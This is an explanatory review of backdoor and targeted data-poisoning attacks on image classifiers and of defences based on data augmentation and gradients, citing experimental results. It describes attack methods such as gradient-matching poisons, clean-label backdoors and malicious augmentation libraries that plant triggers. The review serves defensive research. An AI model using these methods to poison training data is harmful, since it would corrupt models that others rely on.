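# Data Augmentation and Gradient-Based Defences against Backdoor and Targeted Poisoning Attacks

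## What are backdoor and targeted poisoning attacks, and how is a defence measured?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters or inserts a small number of training examples. When someone else trains a model on the data in the usual way, the model makes a mistake that the attacker chose in advance. The risk has grown as developers have come to collect training data from the open web without inspecting most of it. According to earlier work cited in *SAGE* (2026), an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of an image collection such as LAION-400M (40,000 of 400 million images) by buying expired web domains that its index still pointed to.

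Data augmentation (random changes to the training inputs) and gradient-based methods are two families of defence against such attacks. Both change how a model learns.

### Training, and two ways to corrupt it

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters. For each training image, a loss measures how far the classifier's output is from the correct label. The gradient of the loss is the direction of parameter change that increases the loss fastest, so training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. It repeats this many thousands of times on small batches of images, and each step uses the average of the gradients for the individual images, called per-sample gradients. An attacker who controls some of the images can therefore influence training only through the gradients those images contribute to the average.

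In a backdoor attack, the model outputs the answer the attacker chose whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US traffic signs after adding stop signs with a small yellow square, mislabelled as speed-limit signs, to the training data. The network classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

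Targeted poisoning needs no trigger. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) picked one photograph of an otter and faintly altered 0.1% of the training images, all of them pictures of labrador retrievers. A network trained on the result misclassified the otter as a dog, although the otter photograph itself was unaltered. They give the example of a luggage scanner that passes one particular bag as safe. The scanner works normally on other bags, so routine tests don't reveal the attack.

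A backdoor attacker needs access to the input when the model is used, to attach the sticker, but the backdoor then works on any number of inputs. Targeted poisoning requires no such access, but it usually affects only one image. The attack can also fail if that image changes slightly. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) found that one well-known targeted attack succeeded only 7% of the time when the target photograph was mirrored left to right.

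Attacks also differ in whether the poisoned examples are correctly labelled. The stop signs in the traffic experiment carried a false label, which a person checking the data would notice. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) uses the common name for this, a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack, the altered labrador still looks like a labrador and is labelled as one. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) points out that an attacker can therefore put images on the web, wait for a scraper to collect them, and rely on an honest human labeller to complete the attack by labelling them correctly.

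### The attacker's problem in mathematical form

A single formula covers both attacks. In the notation of Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, the attacker wants to solve

$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal C}\ \sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathcal L\big(F(x_i^{t},\theta(\Delta)),\,y_i^{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

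The right-hand part describes the victim's training. The victim has $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and some of the images contain the attacker's changes $\Delta_i$. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the loss $\mathcal L$ of the network $F$. The left-hand part describes the attacker's goal, which is to choose changes that make the trained network give the target images $x_i^t$ the wrong labels $y_i^{\text{adv}}$. In targeted poisoning there is usually one target. In a backdoor attack the targets are all the images to which the attacker might later add the trigger. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly defines poisoning as manipulation that makes standard training optimise an adversarial objective.

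The set $\mathcal C$ holds the attacker's limits, and papers on poisoning give two of them. One is the poison budget, the share of the training set that the attacker may change. Most experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, so the usual budget of 1% means 500 images. The percentage alone does not predict how often an attack succeeds. Schwarzschild and colleagues held it at 1% while varying the size of the dataset, and success rates changed with no consistent trend.

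The perturbation bound limits how much any one pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 allows a change of about 3% of the range, and 16/255 about 6%. The bound is meant to ensure that a "clean-label" image still visibly matches its label. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some attacks published as clean-label had made their images visibly noisy or unrecognisable, and they adopted 8/255 as a common standard. Patch triggers are instead limited to a few pixels, which they may change by any amount.

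Solving the formula exactly is infeasible for a deep network. The changes affect the attacker's loss only through the outcome of training, so to calculate how altering one pixel would shift the final parameters, the attacker would have to differentiate through every training step. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how early attacks on simpler models, such as support vector machines, could solve the inner problem exactly. For deep networks, the MetaPoison attack differentiated through only a couple of training steps at a time, and Geiping and colleagues calculated that even this took as much computation as 8,893 passes of ordinary training. Other attacks replace the problem with an easier one. A patch backdoor, for example, crudely fixes the changes in advance with a simple rule.

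### The gradient matching condition

Geiping and colleagues found a better substitute. Suppose the attacker could simply add the otter to the training set with the label "dog". Training would then lower the loss on that example along with all the others, and the attack would succeed. The rules of a clean-label attack forbid this. But the parameters respond only to gradients, so any other images that produce the same gradient would have the same effect. The attacker therefore wants

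$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal L\big(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\text{adv}}\big)\ \approx\ \frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta \mathcal L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big).$$

The left side is the gradient of the target under the wrong label, and the right side is the average gradient of the $P$ poisons under their own, correct labels. If the two match, every step that trains the network to recognise the altered labradors also moves its prediction for the otter towards "dog".

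Strictly, the condition would have to hold for all the parameter values that the network passes through in training. That is infeasible because gradients vary enormously in size between stages of training. Gradient matching therefore aligns only the directions of the two gradients, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, at a single set of parameters taken from a network already trained on clean data.

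To explain why agreement at one point could carry over to a new network with a different random start, Geiping and colleagues proved that if the overall training gradient stays within 90 degrees of the attacker's gradient, and the steps are small enough, each step of ordinary training also lowers the attacker's loss. They call the angle condition the strongest assumption in the proof, and nothing guarantees that it holds. When they measured the angle, though, it stayed below 90 degrees throughout training on poisoned data, while training on clean data pushed steadily the other way. With this shortcut, poisoning ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images, took under four hours on a graphics processor. They estimated that MetaPoison would take over 500 days.

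### How much of the network does the victim train?

An attack that succeeds every time in one training regime can fail almost completely in another. In training from scratch, the victim starts with random parameters and adjusts all of them on the poisoned data. In transfer learning, the victim adapts an existing network, often a public one, that was trained for another task. The victim may freeze every layer except the last, so that the frozen layers act as a fixed feature extractor. They turn each image into a list of numbers (its features), and the last layer learns to separate the classes in that feature space. Alternatively, the victim may fine-tune the network, which means continuing to train all its layers on the new data.

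Tests also differ in what the attacker knows about the victim's network. In a white-box test the attacker has the network itself. In a grey-box test they know its architecture but not its random initial weights, and in a black-box test they know neither.

### The attacks that recur in tests of defences

Most of the attacks below date from 2017 to 2021, but they are still in use. *SAGE*, from October 2026, uses feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching as its representative clean-label attacks.

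Patch backdoors like BadNets require the least from the attacker, who stamps a small pattern on some training images, usually with a false label. The network learns to rely on the pattern because it is easy to learn. Gu and colleagues controlled the training, but Goldblum and colleagues report later work in which the attacker only supplied data, and far less of it. The same stamped images work on different architectures, and the backdoor can partly survive transfer learning. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored network, originally trained on US signs, on clean Swedish signs. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, a yellow square. Goldblum and colleagues note that fine-tuning all the layers virtually eliminates such a basic backdoor.

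*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced feature collision. The attacker alters a picture of a frog so that its features nearly match those of a chosen airplane. Training then shifts the decision boundary to classify the altered picture as a frog, and the airplane is classified as a frog too. The attacker must know the feature extractor, and the victim must leave it unchanged. Under those conditions, a single poison succeeded in all 1,099 trials on a task of telling dogs from fish. This setting favoured the attacker, because the last layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801) and could fit any poison. When all layers train, the early layers change so that the poison's features move back towards those of the other frogs, while the airplane's features stay where they were. The attack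 then needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target image, to succeed roughly 60% of the time.

The polytope attacks loosen the requirement that the attacker know the extractor. In Convex Polytope, Zhu and colleagues place several poisons around the target in feature space instead of on top of it. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) illustrates this with a ring of altered frogs around an airplane, where a boundary that takes in all the frogs also takes in the airplane. This is provably true for a linear last layer, because a straight boundary with every poison on one side has everything between them on that side too. The enclosure tolerates differences between the attacker's network and the victim's, and the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned and no access to the victim's network. In *Bullseye Polytope*,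 Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) noticed that the target tended to be near the edge of the enclosure. Keeping it at the centre raised success by 26.75% on average when the victim fine-tuned all layers, and made the attack twelve times faster.

Gradient matching, or Witches' Brew, works even when the victim trains a network from scratch. The attacker needs one trained network and the images to be altered, but not the rest of the victim's data. Geiping and colleagues compared gradient matching with the older objectives under the same procedure, using CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer network) and a perturbation bound of 16/255. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials, the Bullseye objective in 3.75% and feature collision in 1.25%.

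*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) applies the same principle to backdoors by matching the poisons' gradient to the average gradient of many images from one class with the trigger patch added. The poisons themselves contain no patch and keep their correct labels, so the trigger never appears in the training data. The attack needs extra computation because the attacker retrains a stand-in network several times while making the poisons. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a bound of 16/255, about 85% of images with the patch received the attacker's label. Two earlier clean-label backdoors averaged around 4% in the same test. Sleeper Agent's success rate fell to 37% when the bound was reduced to 8/255, to 25% with 50 poisons instead of 500, and to about 30% when the poisons came from a single ResNet-18 and the victim used a different architecture.

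Schwarzschild and colleagues put the targeted attacks through one common benchmark, with a bound of 8/255 throughout. TinyImageNet is a smaller relative of ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, last layer only, known network | CIFAR-10, last layer only, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 0% |
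| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | 32% |

The drop from the second column to the third is as striking as any difference between attacks. Bullseye Polytope appears to overtake gradient matching in the last column, which Aghakhani and colleagues emphasise, but the gap is only eleven successes against eight in 25 trials. Gradient matching scores 26% here and 90% in its original paper, mainly because the bounds and training set-ups differ.

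### Measures of success

Attack success rate means slightly different things for the two attacks. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it for backdoors as the probability that an input with the trigger receives the attacker's label. Experimenters can measure this fairly precisely for a single trained network by adding the trigger to a thousand test images. In targeted poisoning, each network is tested on one target, so the rate is the share of trials in which the attack succeeds. Each trial requires training another network, so experimenters run few of them. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 for most tests, and Borgnia and colleagues ran 20. With 20 trials and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so modest differences between two defences can easily be due to chance.

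An attack counts as successful only if the model predicts the label the attacker chose. If a defence changes the model's prediction for the otter from "dog", the attacker's label, to "cat", the attack counts as a failure even though the prediction is still wrong.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary test inputs. A competent attack hardly changes it. In the Sleeper Agent experiment, it was 92.16% with poisons and 92.31% without, so a user who tested only for accuracy would not notice the attack. Clean accuracy also shows how much a defence harms the model. Any defence can lower the attack success rate by damaging the model badly enough, so that rate means little unless clean accuracy is reported with it.

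A defence's measured effectiveness can also depend heavily on whether the attack is adaptive, meaning designed with the defence in mind. Geiping and colleagues show this with random crops and flips, which most people already use in training. Poisons made without crops and flips succeeded in every trial when the victim did not use them, and in 32.5% of trials when the victim did. When the attacker applied the same random changes while making the poisons, success rose back to 91.25%, so a test using only the non-adaptive poisons would have made the defence look much stronger than it was. Borgnia and colleagues similarly make their adaptive poisons on a network trained with the victim's own augmentation.

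### Two ideas for a defence

Filtering out unusual training examples works poorly against gradient matching. Geiping and colleagues found that the poisons' features lie among those of clean images, so filters that look for outliers do little better than guessing. The remaining option is to change the training process.

One defence alters the inputs so that the poisons lose their effect. A clean-label poison is a precise pattern of small changes, and a patch is a particular group of pixels. If training crops the images, mixes them, erases parts of them or adds noise, differently on each pass, the pattern or patch seldom reaches the network intact. Borgnia and colleagues also argue that poisoning relies on a deep network's freedom to "gerrymander" its boundary, drawing a small bulge around one target while classifying everything nearby correctly. Mixing images together with their labels penalises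 such bulges.

The other approach relies on the fact that poisons affect the model only through their gradients. A defender can clip each per-sample gradient to a maximum length and add random noise, as in DP-SGD, a training method designed for privacy. This limits how far a small group of examples can shift the model. A defender can also use gradients to find the poisons. Gradient matching makes the poisons' gradients resemble that of a mislabelled target, and this resemblance can help identify them, although the defender does not know the target during training. Once the target has been misclassified and is known, the defender can try to trace the error back to the poisons with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to one output. A defender who has some suspected poisons, or a guess at the trigger, can try to reverse the damage by gradient ascent,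 which updates the model to increase its loss on those examples until their effect is gone.

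## Does mixing, cutting or erasing parts of training images weaken the attacks?

Developers mixed, cut and erased parts of training images long before anyone tried it as a defence, because networks trained this way usually classify new images more accurately. A defender could adopt the same methods with a few lines of code, without knowing which images the attacker had altered. Borgnia and colleagues proposed this defence in a short 2020 paper, and most of the evidence comes from that paper and an extended version published the following year.

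### How the methods work

Mixup averages several images and averages their labels in the same proportions. A label here is a list of class probabilities, so a picture that is half deer and half truck gets the label "half deer, half truck", and the network learns to output those proportions. For $k$ images with weights $\lambda_i$ that sum to 1, the new training example is

$$\hat x=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i x_i,\qquad \hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i y_i.$$

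Ordinary mixup combines two images, and k-way mixup combines $k$ of them. The 2020 paper used random weights. Its extended version, *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), gave every image the same weight, $1/k$, which made it easier to prove a privacy guarantee for mixup with added noise.

Cutout blacks out a random rectangle. Let $M$ be a grid the size of the image, with zeros inside the rectangle and ones everywhere else. The network then trains on $M\odot x$, where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and the label stays the same. CutMix fills the hole with the matching rectangle from a second image and adjusts the label:

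$$\tilde x=M\odot x_i+(1-M)\odot x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of the picture that comes from the first image. The training program picks $\lambda$ at random, makes the sides of the rectangle $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times those of the image, and centres the rectangle at a random point. In a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels, a rectangle with a quarter of the area measures 16 by 16. If the rectangle comes from a picture of a truck and the rest from a picture of a deer, the label is 25% truck and 75% deer.

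MaxUp can be combined with any of these methods. For each training image $x$, it makes $m$ randomly altered copies $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_m$, computes the loss on each, and trains only on the copy with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{x}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le m}\mathcal L(\tilde x_j,\theta)\Big].$$

Borgnia and colleagues used four cutout copies, so the network always trained on whichever of the four holes made the image hardest to recognise.

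### What mixing does to a poison

If an attacker shifts the pixels of a clean-label poison by up to 16/255, mixing it equally with three other images shrinks the shift to at most 4/255, because each image gets a quarter of the weight. If 1% of the training images are poisons, the other three images are all clean about 97% of the time.

The poison also appears four times as often as it would if the network trained on single images, so the total amount of perturbation in training stays the same, but mixing changes the gradient. In gradient matching, the attacker tuned the perturbation to the gradient of the poison alone, with its own label. A mixture is a different image with a different label, so there is little reason to expect its gradient to point the same way.

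However, if every image of one class carries the patch, mixup gives the network no reason to learn anything else about that class. Suppose the attacker has stamped a patch on every truck. An equal mixture of four images, one of them a truck, contains the patch at a quarter of its contrast and is labelled a quarter truck. If two of the images are trucks, the mixture contains two faint patches and is labelled half truck. The total strength of the patches always matches the truck share of the label, so a network that has learned "patch means truck" makes no mistakes on mixtures.

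CutMix breaks the link between the patch and the label. If a rectangle from a deer image covers the patch, the result is still labelled mostly truck but has no patch. If a small rectangle from a truck image includes the patch, the result has the patch at full strength but is labelled mostly deer. A network that relied on the patch would be wrong in both cases. Borgnia and colleagues explain their results in essentially this way. They say CutMix often produces mixtures that contain part of a truck without the patch, so the network has to learn what trucks look like.

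### Patch backdoors

Both papers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and stamped 4×4 patches on images of one randomly chosen class, leaving their labels correct. They then added the patch to test images of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the patched class. The attacker patched all 5,000 images of the class (10% of the dataset) in the harsher test and 500 (1%, the usual budget) in the milder one. The table gives attack success, with clean accuracy in brackets.

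| Training | Whole class patched, 2020 | Whole class patched, 2021 | 10% of class patched, 2020 | 10% of class patched, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 100% (85%) | 98.3% (85.0%) | 57% (94%) | 45.6% (94.3%) |
| Mixup | 100% (85%) | 99.8% (85.3%) | 42% (95%) | 23.9% (94.4%) |
| CutMix | 36% (94%) | 14.1% (94.2%) | 23% (95%) | 7.0% (95.1%) |

As the worked example suggests, mixup did not weaken the attack when every image of the class had the patch. It helped somewhat when most of them had no patch. CutMix helped in both tests.

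The two papers report different results for CutMix. With the whole class patched, the attack still succeeded 36% of the time in the first paper and 14.1% in the second. The first averaged only four runs and the second 20, each with a different pair of classes. Some pairs are much easier to attack than others, so one unusual pair could shift a four-run average by many points. The success rates without any defence also differ, 57% against 45.6% in the milder test, which suggests chance or small differences in set-up. The 2021 figures are the better estimate, though even in that paper about one triggered image in seven received the attacker's label.

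Borgnia and colleagues also emphasise that CutMix raised clean accuracy by nine points, from 85% to 94%. Most of that gain is repair. When every truck in training has a patch, the network learns little about trucks themselves and then fails on ordinary trucks at test time. Trucks are one class in ten, so losing them costs up to ten points. CutMix made the network learn the class properly and so restored the usual accuracy. In the milder test, where the attack did no such damage, the gain was about one point. (A user would probably notice an attack that cost nine points of accuracy, which makes the milder test the more realistic one.)

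A later experiment by some of the same researchers supports the result. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) put a 4×4 patch, either a noisy checkerboard or a Firefox logo, on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They then pasted random pieces of other training images into each image, which they describe as equivalent to CutMix. The attack's success rate fell from 70% to 26% for the checkerboard and from 80% to 26% for the logo, and clean accuracy fell by about half a percentage point.

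*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), from a different group, reports less encouraging results for mixup and cutout. It tested both as ways to erase two backdoors that each worked 100% of the time. Against a BadNets patch, cutout with a single 3×3 hole reduced the success rate to 28%, and mixup reduced it to 68%. Against the second backdoor, called Trojan, cutout reduced it to 50% and mixup to 96%, and mixup also lowered clean accuracy by more than nine points. The paper concludes that an augmentation weakens a backdoor only if the altered images resemble the trigger. Cutout did best against BadNets because a small square hole looks rather like a small square patch. The comparison did not include CutMix.

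None of these experiments used a patch backdoor designed to get past the defence. An attacker who expected CutMix might spread the trigger over the whole image, so that no pasted rectangle could remove it. Attackers have since done this, though in semi-supervised learning.

### Gradient matching

For targeted poisoning, Borgnia and colleagues used gradient matching to poison 1% of CIFAR-10, with a perturbation bound of 16/255. They trained every network, including those with no other defence, from scratch with the usual random crops and flips. The adaptive attacker made the poisons on a network trained with the same augmentation as the victim's.

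| Training | Success, ordinary attack | Success, adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| MaxUp with four cutouts | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

Mixup halved the success of the ordinary attack, while CutMix hardly reduced it, the reverse of their ranking against patches. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that mixup helps because it trains the network to change its output smoothly between training images, which makes it harder to make the network mislabel one target alone. They offer a similar explanation for MaxUp, citing earlier work that found it in effect penalises large gradients and so smooths the decision boundary.

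The adaptive column matters more to a defender, because augmentation methods are public and an attacker can guess which ones are in use. Four-way mixup held the ordinary attack to a 5% success rate, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 55% of trials. With two-way mixup, the rates were 45% and 72%. This is probably because a mixed image still contains the whole perturbation, only fainter, and an attacker who works with a network trained on mixed images can design a perturbation that remains effective. Only MaxUp kept the adaptive attack's success rate low.

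CutMix appears to do better against the adaptive attack (60%) than against the ordinary one (75%). Borgnia and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the victim uses CutMix still can't predict where the rectangle will fall. That would explain why adapting brings little benefit, but not why an attacker with more information should do worse. Each figure comes from 20 runs, so the 15-point difference amounts to three runs, and chance is the simplest explanation. Their claim that CutMix beats two-way mixup against the adaptive attack is also uncertain, because the gap is 12 points with a standard error of about 15. The drop from 90% to 20% for MaxUp is far too large to be chance.

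The extended paper's figures for these augmentations are the same to within a percentage point, evidently because they come from the same trials, so they don't count as a second test. The paper also adds results on ImageNet. With 0.01% of the images poisoned and ten trials per setting, the attack succeeded 90% of the time without mixing, 50% with two-way mixup and 30% with four-way mixup. Mixup also weakened the attack on CIFAR-10, where the four-way version was more effective and only one attack in 20 succeeded. Borgnia and colleagues give no adaptive results for ImageNet. Mixup helped less against backdoors made by gradient matching. Souri and colleagues found that it reduced Sleeper Agent's success rate only from 85% to 70%.

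### Is there really no accuracy trade-off?

The title of the 2020 paper describes a defence "without an accuracy tradeoff". That is correct for CutMix against patch attacks, but against gradient matching it holds only for the weaker defences, Cutout, CutMix and two-way mixup. Each lowered clean accuracy by about half a percentage point, and the adaptive attack still succeeded against them in 60% to 81% of trials.

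The two settings that nearly stopped the ordinary attack lowered accuracy much more. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 92.1% with no defence to 87.5% with four-way mixup and 86.1% with MaxUp. Four-way mixup produced about 60% more errors than no defence, and MaxUp about three quarters more.

Borgnia and colleagues say that the augmentation defences "lose almost no validation accuracy", but MaxUp, their example of how much these defences can achieve, lost the most accuracy of any augmentation setting. They later acknowledge that four-way mixtures alter the images enough to harm accuracy. A more defensible claim is that augmentation offers a better trade-off between accuracy and protection than DP-SGD, the main alternative at the time. DP-SGD with its stronger noise setting left accuracy at 81.6% and adaptive attack success at 40%, and MaxUp did better on both measures.

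### Attacks on pretrained networks

The 2021 paper also tested four attacks that mainly target networks the victim has adapted from an existing one. Feature collision and Convex Polytope are targeted attacks, and the other two are clean-label backdoors. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, the attacker alters images of the target class so that their features resemble those of images with the trigger, but the trigger never appears in the training data. In the other, called the clean-label backdoor, the attacker distorts images of the target class to make them hard to recognise and then adds a visible trigger, so that the network learns to depend on the trigger. The table also includes activation clustering, a filter that looks for suspicious groups of images in feature space. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

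| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 80% | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| Convex Polytope | 95% | 75% | 70% | 50% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 60% | 55% | 20% | 10% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 65% | 45% | 25% | 15% |

Borgnia and colleagues attribute the difference between the first two rows to how the attacker makes the poisons. In feature collision, the attacker makes each poison separately, and a small disturbance moves it off the target. Convex Polytope poisons surround the target as a group, so mixing can shift several of them and still leave the target enclosed.

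It is less clear that mixing itself causes the drop in success, because these attacks are sensitive to almost any change in training. Schwarzschild and colleagues added only ordinary normalisation and augmentation when pretraining the networks, and success fell by 58 points to 11% for the hidden-trigger backdoor and by 85 points to 1% for the clean-label backdoor. CutMix did about as well against the hidden-trigger backdoor and worse against the clean-label one. For Convex Polytope, the ordinary measures left success at 37% or 12%, depending on the optimisation method, which is lower than with either mixing method in the table. Feature collision is the exception, since ordinary augmentation left success at 42% to 51% and mixing left it at 5%. The set-ups differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a defender who already uses standard augmentation may gain much less from mixup or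 CutMix than the table suggests.

### Learning from mostly unlabelled images

In semi-supervised learning, the developer has labels for only a few images, and the network predicts labels for the rest. FixMatch, a popular method of this kind, has the network predict the label of a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled image. If the prediction's confidence is high enough, FixMatch then trains the network to predict the same label for a heavily altered copy. An attacker can exploit this without changing any labels by adding a trigger to some unlabelled images of the target class. The network predicts the class correctly and learns to associate the trigger with it.

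FixMatch training already includes heavy augmentation, which weakens small patches. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a BadNets-style patch on 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 images succeeded only 13% of the time against FixMatch. Attackers responded with triggers that repeat a fine pattern over the whole image. Two of these, Mosaic and Freq, succeeded 94% and 90% of the time in the same setting. Cutting out part of an image can't remove a pattern that covers all of it, so CutMix would presumably work poorly against such triggers in ordinary supervised training too.

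Wang and colleagues propose a three-part defence. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, which smooths away fine patterns and keeps larger shapes. Early in training, the network learns from the unlabelled images only which classes each image does *not* belong to. They reason that a network can easily link a trigger to one class, but has much more difficulty linking it to the exclusion of all the others.

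In the second stage of training, the defence mixes each confidently classified unlabelled image with a labelled one:

$$\tilde x=\lambda' x_{\text{labelled}}+(1-\lambda')x_{\text{unlabelled}},\qquad \lambda'=\max(\lambda,1-\lambda).$$

The last expression always gives the labelled image at least half the weight. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter the labelled images, because there are few of them and someone has checked them. The trigger is still present after mixing, but it appears in pictures labelled mostly as horses, ships and so on, which weakens its link to the attacker's class. This avoids the weakness of ordinary mixup against a fully patched class, where mixing weakens the trigger and its label together.

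They tested each part separately against Mosaic. The table gives attack success, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| FixMatch with | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.8% (94.2%) | 91.8% (71.1%) |
| Mixing only | 26.7% (93.9%) | 53.8% (70.4%) |
| Blur only | 8.9% (92.6%) | 11.2% (59.4%) |
| "Not this class" labels only | 1.2% (86.4%) | 0.2% (53.1%) |
| Blur and "not this class" labels | 0.4% (84.1%) | 0.3% (51.3%) |
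| All three | 2.5% (93.4%) | 3.2% (65.4%) |

Blurring and the unusual labels provide most of the protection against the trigger, but they greatly reduce accuracy. Mixing alone is the weakest of the three defences, but adding it to the other two recovers nine points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100, while raising attack success by only two or three points.

Wang and colleagues say in their abstract that the method does not sacrifice clean accuracy. That is nearly true on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100, which has equally small images in a hundred classes, clean accuracy was 5.7 points lower with the full defence than with Mosaic. They acknowledge in the text that the method sometimes reduces accuracy, and they suspect that the blur removes useful detail from small images. All five attacks in their main comparison predate the defence. The obvious adaptive attack would use a broad, smooth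 trigger that survives blurring.

Pal, Wang and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, studied a related method in which the labelled images may contain poisons too. They first tried about 30 augmentations on test images with triggers, using networks with three different backdoors, and none worked reliably against all three. The best was a severe combination of cropping the image to half, enlarging it again and turning it upside down.

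They then used this combination to relabel the training data. A network trained on the poisoned images predicts a new label for each labelled image after it has been cropped and flipped, which usually spoils the trigger. A second round of training uses these predictions instead of the original labels. When 1% of the unlabelled images had the trigger, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 2–5%. When 10% had it, the rate was still 51–75%. Clean accuracy was five to nine points lower than with the same relabelling without cropping and flipping.

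The approach can also work without labels. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) reports that i-CutMix, a variant of CutMix, lowered attack success sufficiently by itself on datasets with 0.5% and 1% of the images poisoned. It also gave better clean accuracy than PatchSearch, a method that removes suspected poisons. Combining i-CutMix with removal gave better results than removal alone, presumably because the augmentation can weaken poisons that the filter misses.

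### Attacks through the augmentation step

All these defences assume that the augmentation code is trustworthy. Developers usually take this code from public libraries, and few read it. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) showed that a malicious library can insert a backdoor even if every image in the original dataset is clean.

Their simplest attack rotates a random share of the training images by 45 degrees and changes their labels to class 0. After training, anyone can make the network output class 0 by rotating an image. On CIFAR-10 this worked every time, and clean accuracy didn't fall. Blurring was an equally effective trigger. CutMix also worked as a trigger, with 99% success on CIFAR-10 and no loss of accuracy. It is harder to notice because genuine CutMix code changes labels too.

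In the second attack, the library includes a generative network that makes new training images. The attacker trains it to turn some images of one class into images of another class with the trigger added. Each output keeps its input's label. The malicious behaviour is in the network's weights, so someone reading the code wouldn't find it. On handwritten digits, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time, but clean accuracy fell from 99% to 83%, which a user would notice.

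The third attack produces only images that a non-malicious library could also have produced. AugMix blends an image with several transformed copies of itself, using random weights. Rance and colleagues chose the weights instead. Their malicious code trains its own copy of the victim's model, calculates the gradient that a batch of images with a real trigger would give, and adjusts the blending weights until a batch of clean, correctly labelled images gives nearly the same gradient. This is gradient matching again, applied to the blending weights instead of the pixels. After ten ordinary passes through the data, ten such batches were enough for up to 96% success, though clean accuracy fell by almost five points.

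Rance and colleagues expect augmentation to work less well as a defence against their first attack than against BadNets, because another transformation applied afterwards wouldn't undo the rotation. They didn't test this. They advise checking both the code and the output of augmentation libraries, but the output is hard to check in practice. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) points out that augmentation makes a new version of the dataset in every pass, so keeping a record would mean storing a full copy each time. Normally nobody stores these copies, so there is nothing to inspect afterwards.

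Image generators have since become a common source of extra training data, especially for people with few real images. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, found that earlier clean-label backdoors work poorly on generated images. COMBAT, a recent one, averaged 23% success over six datasets with the trigger in real images and 8% with it in generated ones. Their explanation is that a clean-label trigger works best when it makes the image hard to recognise, because the network then has to rely on the trigger. After they added the trigger, a clean classifier tended to remain more confident of the correct class for generated images than for real ones.

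They therefore inserted the trigger while the image was being generated. Stable Diffusion, the generator they used, starts from a noisy internal representation and removes the noise in many steps. Partway through, the attack changes the representation $z$ to $(1+w)z+b$. The attacker trains $w$ and $b$ in advance so that a classifier assigns the finished images to the target class. The remaining steps smooth away visible traces of the change.

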